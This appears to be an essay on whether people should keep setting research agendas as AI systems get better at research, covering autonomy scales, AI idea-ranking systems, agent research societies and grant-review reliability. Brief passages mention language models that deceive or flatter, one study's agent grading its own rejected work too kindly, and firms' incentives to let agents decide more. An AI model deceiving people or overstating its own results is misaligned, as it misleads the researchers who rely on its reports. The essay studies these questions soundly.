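# Human choice of research questions when AI does research better than people

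## Who chooses research questions, and what AI systems have begun to do

Every field of science has more open questions than anyone has the time, money or equipment to study, so somebody has to choose among them. A research agenda is the set of questions that a researcher, field, funder, firm or country decides to pursue, in order of priority. People have always set these agendas, sometimes by deliberate planning and often through thousands of uncoordinated decisions. AI systems now do a growing share of the work that follows, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and some also propose questions. If AI systems become better than people at picking fruitful topics, should people still decide what science studies?

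### The levels at which people choose

The choice rarely happens in one place. Take an imaginary case, research on infections that antibiotics no longer cure:

- A legislature votes extra money for the subject. In effect it ranks these infections above whatever else the money could have paid for.
- The public agency that receives the money (the funder) has to narrow the subject down. It might invite proposals on how resistance spreads in hospitals, and leave farms for a later year.
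- A drug company looks at the same problem and asks whether a new antibiotic could earn back its cost. It may drop the subject, or pay only for the part that could lead to a product.
- The head of a university laboratory wins a grant from the agency and decides that her group will study how bacteria pass resistance genes to one another.
- A researcher in the group picks the question that will fill the next two years, say, how one particular piece of DNA gets from one species of bacterium into another.

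The researcher is free to choose, but only within limits set by the legislature, the agency and the head of the laboratory. The legislature does not know that this piece of DNA exists. Someone different therefore chooses the question at each level, and a machine could take over the choice at one level while people keep it at the others.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) propose that institutions and the communities that research affects should set its goals and priorities and decide how to use it. Researchers should choose hypotheses, methods and interpretations within those priorities. They admit that the boundary is blurred. For instance, deciding how much evidence is enough involves values as well as method, because it depends partly on how bad a wrong answer would be. They also concede that current practice falls short of this ideal.

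### Agenda-setting, execution and degrees of autonomy

*Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) distinguishes execution from agenda-setting, which helps describe what AI systems have and have not taken over. Execution is carrying out research on a question that someone has already set. Agenda-setting is deciding which questions, hypotheses or experiments are promising enough to pursue, which shapes where science goes.

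Khosrowi's example of execution is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. The 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry recognised its success. Biologists already knew what they wanted to find, what an answer would look like and why it mattered, but they lacked a fast way to find it. Khosrowi notes that machine learning tends to do well on problems like this, where the boundaries are clear, good data are plentiful, the space of possible answers is too large to search by experiment, and people have little idea where to look first. Execution in this sense can be extremely hard, and no person could have done what AlphaFold did at that speed, but it was people who decided that protein shapes were worth knowing.

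Developers have since built programs meant to set research agendas by predicting which topics will become popular or recommending ideas to researchers. Khosrowi calls scientists' adoption of these programs largely speculative for now.

Many arrangements lie between pure execution and full control of the agenda. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts them into six levels by how much people intervene.

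| Level | What the system does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performs only the calculations and searches that someone explicitly requests | The question, the hypotheses, the experiments and the conclusions |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a set of data | The task, the inputs and what the result means |
| 2 | Combines several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | The research programme, with repeated selection and approval along the way |
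| 3 | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | The objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Formulates subsidiary questions and investigates them within a broad domain | High-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Nothing within the process of discovery itself |

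Up to level 3, a person chooses the research question. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, seems to fall in this range. It formed hypotheses, then chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, but people had chosen yeast genetics as its subject. At level 4, the system chooses the smaller questions, while people still choose the domain and the goals. In the resistant infections case, a level 4 system would replace the researcher who picked the piece of DNA, and perhaps the head of the laboratory, but the agency and the legislature would carry on much as before. People stop choosing the important problems only at level 5.

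These levels measure how much people leave to the system, not how good it is. King states that a level 3 system may make an important discovery, that a level 5 system may produce trivial or wrong work, and that people may keep a highly capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons. Greater ability therefore does not by itself move a system up the table, because people must also choose to leave more to it.

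Other papers have drawn similar scales, and several put the top boundary in the same place. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a model for mathematics and web search, AI reaches the highest level when it identifies research objectives as well as pursuing them. The developers rated their own use of AI task by task. Running experiments reached the level just below the top, while designing the model's architecture was two levels below that. A single grade for a whole project can therefore hide who decides what. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses four questions instead of a single grade: who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. A laboratory could hand the last three roles to AI and still choose the objective itself.

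### Where things stand

In most published systems, a person still sets the direction of the research. Fujimura (2026) gives some of the best-known examples in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. The AI Scientist, a program that takes machine-learning research from idea to written paper, works within a subfield that its user specifies. Google's AI co-scientist works on research goals that scientists give it, and Jr. AI Scientist starts from an existing paper. For the second version of The AI Scientist, the team also picked the most promising output to submit to a workshop. According to King's survey, present systems usually work in domains that people chose and rarely decide which problems are important. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey from May, describes the upper levels of its scale as targets that few current systems have reached.

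There are some partial exceptions. The agents in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) propose new objectives as the work proceeds. Scientists can approve or revise each objective, comment only on the results, or let the agents run alone. The developers recommend the last option only where the constraints of the domain are clear and the system has earned trust.

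Fujimura's own system goes further. A person names an area in one or two sentences, and the agent then writes candidate questions, scores them and picks one, with nobody filtering the results. In five consecutive runs, it went from there to a revised paper without any research advice from a person. The description of the area still seems to have strongly influenced the questions. In one development run, the instructions set the field as computer science, and nine of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about computer systems. For the next run, Fujimura removed the field and added a hint about societal problems and open data, and 14 of the 15 candidates concerned societal problems. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so this was not a controlled comparison. It does suggest that a person can keep much of the control over the research agenda by describing the area, even when the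 agent chooses the question.

Companies that build AI systems also use them in their own research, and two have published figures on the extent of this use. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) states that "People still set our research priorities" and that people judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also claims that OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Carrying out such tasks is execution in the terms used above.

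OpenAI offers two measurements that bear on the claim. Its staff sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The planning figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a question that takes one sentence to choose may take a million lines of code to answer. An agent could therefore have considerable influence over priorities even if planning were a tiny share of its output.

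OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) says that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and maintains that "humans are still central to AI development". The company warns that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over.

The November report also covers where the ideas came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who worked on pre-training (the first, general stage of training a model) credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another reported having the main idea but said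 it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

Having an idea is different from deciding to pursue it, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Codex made that decision. But the two models were released only a couple of months apart, which is a short time in which to see any shift. OpenAI's staff still rate AI below themselves at picking promising directions, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), although one pre-training researcher was not at all sure that this advantage would last.

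Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own measure in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale that Anthropic borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, so a person still picks the task. At the next and highest level, the AI would identify the problem itself, decide what work it required, and then build, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic says Claude has not reached that level in any part of the work it measured.

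All these figures come from the companies themselves, and the companies' AI systems helped produce some of them. At Anthropic, Claude used internal records to examine how staff carried out about 15,000 tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the grades, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has provided something closer to an outside check. It worked with Anthropic from August to the end of October and interviewed staff. It concluded that staff use the models mainly as assistants and that progress does not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that these could soon matter more. However, Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could censor the public version of the findings, and that METR acknowledged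 the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

The available evidence suggests that, for now, people set the priorities, both in published systems and inside the laboratories. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports an internal Anthropic study which found that AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input such as instructions, decisions or approvals. This puts some pressure on the arrangement, because a firm that wants faster research has an incentive to shorten the wait, and one way is to let the agents decide more.

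### The question in its hard form

The simplest defence of human choice is that people are better at choosing research questions. King, writing in August 2026, lists the ability to identify questions that are important "rather than merely tractable" among the remaining strengths of human scientists. OpenAI's researchers say much the same about themselves. If they are right, people have a good reason to choose the questions today, but that reason will hold only until machines can choose them equally well.

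AI agents may already make some narrower choices better than experienced researchers do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce each of ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The best of the agents' methods outperformed the researchers' methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The people running the study chose the problems, and public tests existed to score the answers, so the result is evidence about choosing an approach, not about choosing a question. Still, it counts against the general claim that agents need an experienced researcher to point them in the right direction, though a narrower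 version of that claim could hold.

Heidari and Mohseni assume that, in the central work of science, AI systems are more accurate than people, show less bias and get more done with the same effort. They call this assumption deliberately strong, and they make it so that they will not have to keep retreating as AI improves. It covers only competence and leaves open whether AI systems share human values or would act on them. The assumption serves as a test, so readers need not believe that such systems exist or soon will. A reason for human choice that holds even when AI is better than people also holds for today's flawed systems. Reasons that fail the test may still justify caution for now. Heidari and Mohseni treat the evidence that current AI tools narrow the range of topics as a reason of this kind, because better systems might remove the problem.

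Someone who argues that AI should choose research questions because it chooses better has to show that it does, and for which level of choice. Picking the most informative next experiment has a fairly clear measure of success. It is much less clear what it would mean to be more accurate than a legislature about whether resistant infections matter more than soil erosion, and part of the disagreement is over whether "accurate" is the right word for such a judgment.

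If AI is better than people at choosing research questions, in any sense of "better", one view is that it should choose. Each time people overrule it, they give up knowledge they could have had, and in medicine some patients wait longer for a cure as a result. Heidari and Mohseni defend the opposite view, that people should keep choosing. They argue that deciding which questions matter means deciding what a community cares about, and that such a decision gets its authority from the people who deliberate over it, no matter how well a machine could have predicted the result.

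## How AI systems pick research topics, and what their success measures

It is hard to tell whether an AI system picks better research topics than people do, because a topic's value can take decades to show, and people may still disagree about it then. Developers have therefore trained and tested their systems on things they can measure sooner, such as whether researchers went on to study a topic, whether experts found an idea interesting, and whether other AI agents ranked a hypothesis above others.

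### Predicting what researchers will study next

The oldest of these methods treats choosing a topic as forecasting. Khosrowi describes one example, Science4Cast, a competition that Krenn and colleagues presented in a 2023 paper. It starts from a map of AI research in which each point is a concept, and a line joins two concepts once researchers have connected them. The map includes dates, so a program can work from the field as it stood at some time *t*.

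For each pair of concepts that has no line yet, the program estimates how likely a line is to appear by a later time, *t* + *δ*. One possible pair is "image synthesis" and "generative adversarial networks", a technique in which two neural networks compete to produce realistic data. The output is in effect a list of pairs, ranked by how likely researchers are to connect them. The developers compared ten programs by checking their estimates against the later map. A program does well if its estimates match the connections researchers actually made.

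Krenn and colleagues called predicting what scientists will work on "a first crucial step" towards suggesting high-impact topics. Gu and Krenn took a further step in 2024 with a program that predicts which unexplored pairs of concepts will become highly cited.

A program that predicts what researchers will discover can also look for promising discoveries they are likely to miss. Sourati and Evans based such predictions in materials and medicine partly on who had studied what and with whom, because a researcher who knows a material is more likely to test it for some property if a former collaborator has worked on that property. They called the program's suggestions of what researchers would miss "alien", and reported that these suggestions outperformed published discoveries.

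### Predicting what experts will find interesting

SciMuse, which Gu and Krenn also built in 2024, relies on expert opinion. A language model wrote ideas for research projects, and 110 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rated how interesting 4,400 of them were on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5, including 394 (about 9%) that scored 5.

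Gu and Krenn then used the ideas and their ratings to train two further systems to predict how interesting experts would find a new idea. Training rewarded agreement with the raters, and the resulting systems can score new ideas without consulting an expert. Gu and Krenn suggested that national funding agencies might find such methods useful.

Interest is sensible to measure, since few people will work for two years on a question that bores them. But a program that predicted the ratings perfectly would only reproduce the raters' taste, and would miss anything they tend to overlook. If the agency in the resistant infections case ranked proposals this way, it would learn which ones research leaders would like, but not which ones patients or farmers needed.

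### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

A scientist gives Google's Co-Scientist a research goal and any constraints. Several agents built on Google's Gemini model then propose, criticise and revise hypotheses. Agents also compare the hypotheses in a tournament, and the scientist receives the highest-ranked ones and can ask questions or request changes. The system can search the literature and specialist databases while it works, but the ranking rests on the agents' judgment, so scientists still need experiments to find out whether a winning hypothesis is true.

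An early test, in 2025, used a question similar to the imaginary researcher's, about how DNA moves between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London asked the system about a mechanism of gene transfer that the group had already worked out but not published. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's result. The group also reported that some of the five best hypotheses had led to new research in its laboratories. This is good evidence that the system can find a plausible answer to a hard question, but the group supplied the question.

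*Nature* published a fuller study of Co-Scientist in May 2026. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, describes one of its applications, a search for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Researchers tested some of the system's proposals on four lines of leukaemia cells and one line of non-cancerous cells. The compound KIRA6 was most active against one leukaemia line and less active against two others. In a separate 2025 study, two of three drugs the AI recommended reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown liver tissue.

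These results are stronger evidence than the agents' ranking, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. They are still a long way from a treatment, as Thakur points out. Scientists set the objective and decided which proposals to test, so a success partly reflects their choices. To compare the system with experts, someone would have to use the same cells to test compounds that experts had picked without it.

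Robin, another system featured in *Nature* that month, goes a little further by using the results of one experiment to suggest the next. Researchers used it to study a disease that damages central vision, and after the first experiments it recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with a particular compound. The measurement turned up a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, which gave the researchers something new to investigate. Robin could influence each later step, but people had chosen which disease to study.

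### When agents choose their own questions

The largest recent test left more of the choice to the agents. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked on a shared site run by alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that people provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Times Higher Education reports that the agents chose the specific hypotheses, designs and analyses, and that each typically took a single study from literature review to publication.

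The organisers, Ahmad and colleagues, compared the results with human work in two ways. First, they took 202 agent studies and matched them with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the papers out of 10 without knowing who had written them. The Russian site iXBT gives the averages in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

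| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents did much better than people on rigour and slightly worse on novelty. However, Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. There is also reason to distrust the judges, because in another part of the project, all 21 set-ups in which an AI judged papers by their text alone failed a basic check that used text with the words scrambled.

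The gap was much larger in the second comparison. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, against 20% of the agents' studies. Maier, who puts the human figure at 90%, explains that this comparison covered only continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without it losing what it learned before. It compared the agents' 125 core studies with 166 human papers. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers but only 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies went no further than diagnosing a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves.

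The gap probably overstates how much worse the agents were at choosing questions. All 166 human papers had been accepted at major conferences, where reviewers look for novelty, while the agents' studies had passed no comparable filter. Against ordinary preprints, the agents trailed by only 0.4 points out of 10. The project also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, which may have left agents with less reason to look for a winning method. Some of the difference arose after the question was chosen. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

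The agents seem to have chosen cautiously. Without human direction, they mostly studied small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores followed an early leader instead of exploring. Ahmad and colleagues expect stronger models to fix many of the coding errors, but conclude that "formulating original scientific questions" still depends on people. Their evidence supports this for the agents they tested and the kind of work those agents did. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that all the research was computational, and that the laboratories' own accounts of how much people had intervened were not fully verified.

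Fujimura, whose agent picked its own question from a one- or two-sentence description of an area, offers a closer look at what moves the choice. Over 13 development runs, small changes to the instructions went along with large changes in the topics:

- When the instructions welcomed "problems of the AI era" and gave marks for them, most of the candidate questions were about AI or tools for AI (9 of 16 with one model and 8 of 11 with another).
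- When the instructions described the readers as future AI research agents, one model wrote almost entirely about the behaviour of language models and about research practice, with 16 of 19 candidates in one run and 15 of 18 in the next.
- When the readers became researchers and practitioners in computer science, a different model wrote no candidates about AI or research practice, and 11 of its 15 were about computer systems.

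None of these comparisons was controlled, and some of the influences were accidental. In one run, 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, apparently because the instructions had set limits of that kind on the run itself.

Fujimura then froze the instructions and reported five runs in full. The agent scored each candidate on seven qualities and chose by the total of the scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. A second model criticised the five leading candidates. In every run, its comments changed how the agent carried out the study but not which study it chose.

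The agent proposed 77 candidate studies in nine fields of social and environmental research. Four of the five it chose used the same type of satellite data, even though no run had access to the others. The procedure required a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check the answers against, and few subjects have both. In one run, the agent dropped its second-highest-scoring candidate, on whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it could not obtain the model.

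Two outside AI models reviewed the finished papers and gave the questions average marks of 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the design of the study. The agent had scored its own candidate questions for unpredictability, so either its scores were too generous or the reviewers applied a tougher standard. No one had checked either set of scores against human judgment, so it is hard to say which to trust.

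### Judging ideas after someone has carried them out

An idea can look original in a proposal and turn out to be impractical or empty, so it is fairer for reviewers to compare human and AI ideas after experts have carried them out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a survey from September 2026, describes an experiment of this type with models from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers of the proposals rated a language model's ideas more novel than researchers' ideas, but less feasible. After experts had carried out the same ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the human projects higher.

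This is a serious problem for systems such as SciMuse, which learn from ratings of ideas that nobody has tried. The ratings in this experiment favoured the AI's ideas, but the results of carrying them out did not. That is a good reason to doubt ratings of untried ideas. However, the survey found no later results for the test, and the models involved are now old, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether AI's or people's ideas would do better today.

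Developers of newer systems claim better results. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of the papers from its autonomous research system met high acceptance standards, and that the system's papers scored above the average for accepted papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI reviewers scored both the AI papers and the human ones, so the two groups at least had the same judges. But a system can learn to write papers that AI reviewers like without learning to choose better questions.

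*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides some evidence of what human reviewers might have said. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. On one of the papers, the agent mostly rated its own work a milder "weak reject". The agents also gave too much weight to one of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

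The agents in this study did not choose the questions, only how to pursue them, and they did that badly. They handled the literature and the engineering without help but struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved a week of computing time and to recognise when an approach had failed. Two papers are too few to generalise from, but choosing a research question requires the same sort of judgment, with less information to base it on.

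### Why a likely topic may not be a good one

Khosrowi argues that even if the tests improved and a system predicted the course of research almost perfectly, this would not show that it picked good topics. Developers cannot directly measure whether a topic is worth pursuing, so they train systems on things they can observe, such as citations or new links between concepts, and hope that these correlate with a topic's value. They do to some extent, but what researchers study also depends on who has money, whose work is visible and who knows whom, and an accurate forecast has to account for those factors too.

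For example, two institutes may be likely to combine their specialities simply because their researchers often meet. A good forecasting program will learn this and rank the combination highly. It will give a low score to a more fruitful combination between two groups that have never heard of each other, and that score will be correct as a forecast.

Khosrowi notes that developers often move from predicting research topics to recommending them, and that this step needs an argument. Past research reflects hype and biases in funding and publication, so a system that extends past patterns will tend to repeat them. Its data also leaves out work that researchers abandoned or could not get published. If the system's target is citations, the prestige of the people and places cited also affects which topics it picks. Commercial money also influences what gets studied.

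How likely researchers are to come up with an idea doesn't show whether it is good. Sourati and Evans reverse the forecast by looking for ideas that researchers would probably miss, but researchers miss bad ideas as well as good ones.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist wrote hundreds of papers in a week. One proposed measuring how far a neural network can be compressed as a way to study "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. A human researcher later independently pursued and published a similar idea. This shows that the program could produce an idea that a person would also think worth trying, but not how good the other papers were or whether anyone could have picked this one out beforehand.

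Developers could choose another target, but every target has its own bias. A system optimized for surprising results may recommend work that fits badly with existing theory and attracts little funding, while one optimized for citations may fail to recommend that work. Choosing between these targets means deciding what research should be for, which training a system does not settle.

### When researchers follow the predictions

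Another difficulty is that once researchers start to use the system, its predictions may be performative, meaning that they change the thing they predict. Khosrowi's example is a forecast that a bank will run short of cash, which leads customers to withdraw their money and so causes the shortage. A prediction can also undermine itself, as when a forecast of many infections makes people more careful and so prevents the infections.

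A prediction about research can make itself more or less likely to come true. If a respected system rates a topic as promising, some researchers will take it up for that reason, and others will avoid it because they expect too much competition. Developers usually test their systems on old papers, which the predictions could not have affected. Once a system is in use, a correct prediction may mean that the system can forecast research, or only that people followed its suggestion.

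Accuracy at predicting which topics researchers will take up can be a misleading measure of a system's success, because publishing the predictions can change what researchers choose. Suppose a system publishes a list of 50 topics that it expects researchers to take up, and 15 of them are worth pursuing. Without the list, researchers would have taken up 20 of the 50, so the system's accuracy would have been 40%. But funders and supervisors read the list, and researchers take up 40 of the topics. Measured accuracy rises to 80%, although the same 15 topics are worth pursuing as before.

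If researchers had reacted to the list by avoiding its topics, and had taken up only 10 of them, accuracy would have fallen to 20%, even though the list would have been no worse.

The important comparison is between what researchers study now and what they would have studied without the system. Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that a system can have on their choice of topics. Suppose researchers have time for only 40 topics. To take up 20 extra topics from the list, they have to drop 20 that were not on it.

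| Effect | What happens | Topics in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Researchers study a topic they would have studied anyway, but sooner | Up to 20, of which 9 are worth pursuing |
| Expansion | Researchers take up a worthwhile topic they would otherwise have missed | 5 |
| Misdirection | Researchers take up a topic that is not worth pursuing and that they would otherwise have left alone | 15 |
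| Foreclosure | Researchers give up a worthwhile topic they would otherwise have studied | 8 |
| Prevention | Researchers avoid a topic that is not worth pursuing and that they would otherwise have studied | 12 |

Without the list, researchers would have studied 17 worthwhile topics: the 9 on the list that they would have chosen anyway and the 8 that they dropped. With the list, they study 14, so it has made things worse unless reaching those 9 sooner makes up for the loss.

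Now suppose that only 2 of the 20 dropped topics were worthwhile. Researchers would still study 14 worthwhile topics with the list and would have studied 11 without it, so the list has helped. Measured accuracy is 80% in both cases because they differ only in the topics that nobody studied, and those topics produce no papers to count.

The effect could be stronger where a system also controls the money. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes Research City, a population of AI research agents with its own funding scheme. An official called the mayor issues calls for proposals, agent laboratories apply, and a panel scores the applications. The first calls drew around 150 proposals and funded a few tens of them, and people took no part between the opening of a call and the first project reports. The mayor wrote each later call in response to the laboratories' papers, so the calls narrowed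 as the laboratories' work did. Anyone checking the calls against the laboratories' interests would have found an excellent match, partly because the calls and interests had shaped each other.

AI suggestions may still be worth considering despite these five effects. Khosrowi accepts that a system that never influenced research would be useless. The effects also apply to human advice. A famous scientist's list of open problems can send a whole field in one direction, and no one can rerun history to see what the field would have done without it. The argument is only that predictive accuracy can't settle whether AI systems or people choose research questions better.

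### What would show that a system chooses better

Khosrowi suggests that finding out may require experiments on how a system changes what researchers do. The agency in the resistant infections case could run one. It would ask the system for 50 research questions and a group of experienced researchers for another 50, with the same budget and information. An editor would rewrite all of them in one style. The agency would then fund 20 questions drawn at random from each list, without telling the research teams where their question came from.

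The draw would have to be random, because if people chose which questions to fund, as scientists chose which of Co-Scientist's proposals to test, no one could tell how much of a success was due to the system. The agency would also have to publish the results for all 40 questions, including the failures.

A trial like this would compare the two lists, but it could not detect foreclosure, because every team would be working on a question it had been given. To detect that, the agency would need a second experiment, in which it could give the system's list to some randomly chosen laboratories, withhold it from others, and follow what both groups studied. If the laboratories with the list took up more worthwhile questions, after subtracting the ones they gave up, that would be evidence in the system's favour. The agency would have to stop the list from reaching the other laboratories, which would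 be difficult if the list were good, because people would talk about it.

Both experiments would be slow. It might take ten years to learn whether a question about how bacteria share genes was worth asking, and by then nobody would be using the system that the agency had tested. Early signs, such as whether a study gave a clear answer or other laboratories built on it, would help, but they have some of the same problems as citations. The results would also apply only to the level of choice that the agency had tested. Evidence that a system picked better questions about resistant infections would not show that it could decide how much money the subject should get.

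Before seeing any results, the agency would also have to decide what counts as a worthwhile question. Khosrowi holds that steering research improves it only if it is clear which values the system is following, the community concerned accepts them, and the system succeeds in promoting them. An experiment can test the last condition. If the agency counted only publications, the side that was better at choosing questions that lead to publications would win, and patients with resistant infections might be no better off.

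## The case for letting the better chooser choose

If an agency ran experiments like these for years, and the AI system's questions kept turning out better than the researchers' by a measure of success that everyone concerned accepted, the agency would need a reason to keep choosing questions itself.

### A system with a good record

In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), four groups of scientists set out their views and then answer one another. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman argue that people should decide which problems science works on, however capable AI becomes. Schulz and colleagues reply that if a system has "proven itself to select topics in a very fruitful and productive manner", scientists should not refrain from using it, as long as the work stays within ethical and legal guidelines. In their view, scientists should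 take any help they can get with choosing topics, because they often can't know in advance which directions will be fruitful.

The 2023 preprint, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues' *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?*, used bolder wording. In it, the system decides to work on a topic, and the question is "should we stop it?" In the published version, people employ the system to work on the topic. The preprint's wording means that anyone who wants to stop a successful system has to justify interfering, whereas people who employ a system have already made a decision and can later change it.

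Both versions leave people some control, because people write the guidelines. But guidelines mostly rule things out. In the resistant infections case, they might stop the system from proposing a trial on patients who had not consented, without setting whether hospitals or farms should come first. The system could follow every rule and still neglect a subject the public cared about.

Accepting help is also different from handing over the choice. The agency could get help by asking the system for 200 questions and picking 100 itself. To justify letting the system pick the 100 as well, Schulz and colleagues need the further claim that the agency's picking makes the results worse or slows them down for no benefit.

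In medicine, people can die when research is worse or slower. Heidari and Mohseni, who want people to keep choosing the questions, state this objection to their own view: if AI-driven science could cure a disease years sooner, people will die because others insisted on leading the research. They give no figures, but if an infection killed 20,000 people a year and the system's choice of questions would have brought a treatment three years earlier, leaving the choice to people could lead to up to 60,000 more deaths. The real number would probably be smaller, because better questions don't shorten clinical trials or get a drug to every patient. Even a small fraction of it would be a lot of deaths to accept so that people could keep choosing.

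The harm from choosing the wrong question is also easy to overlook. When an agency turns down a question that would have led to a cure, no one knows that a cure was missed, and the patients who die without it do not know that the agency's decision contributed to their deaths.

### How well people choose

The argument is stronger if people choose badly, and some evidence suggests they do. Even Botvinick and Gershman accept that generating new questions has become harder as the possibilities have multiplied.

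Much of the evidence comes from grant review, in which experts score applications and a funder pays for the best. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 of the 134,991 reviews they had collected from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means that more of the variation in scores comes from differences between the applications and less from other things, such as who read them.

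Funders average several reviews, which helps. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The four funders averaged three to five reviews per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, which researchers commonly treat as good, the most reliable funder would need eight reviewers per application and the least reliable would need 14.

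Even when reviewers agree, their scores may not predict how well a grant will do. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, all with review scores in the best 20 percentiles. When they compared a grant whose papers earned more citations than the median with one whose papers earned fewer, the more cited grant had the better review score only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations.

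Reviewers are better at telling weak applications from strong ones. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, cite an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants with a wider range of scores. In that analysis, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. They suggest that reviewers can identify the top 2% and the poor performers, but can't rank the applications in between. The line between funding and rejection usually falls among those middle applications. In one competition, applicants who landed just above the line went on to accumulate more than twice as much funding as those just below it.

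*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) found a similar pattern in reviewer agreement. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application met a hypothetical cut-off score for funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015), however, reports high agreement between reviewers for a European Union scheme, even before they had discussed the proposals.

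One reason to be careful with this evidence is that most of the prediction studies count citations, which are a poor guide to a topic's value, just as they are a poor target for AI systems.

Disagreement between reviewers is also not necessarily error. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than other reviewers, but specialists' scores showed about 15% more disagreement, perhaps because experts see more of the issues on which informed people can reasonably differ. Two reviewers may both understand an application fully and still disagree about whether farms matter more than hospitals. An AI system that always gave the same application the same score would remove the disagreement, but that score could still be wrong.

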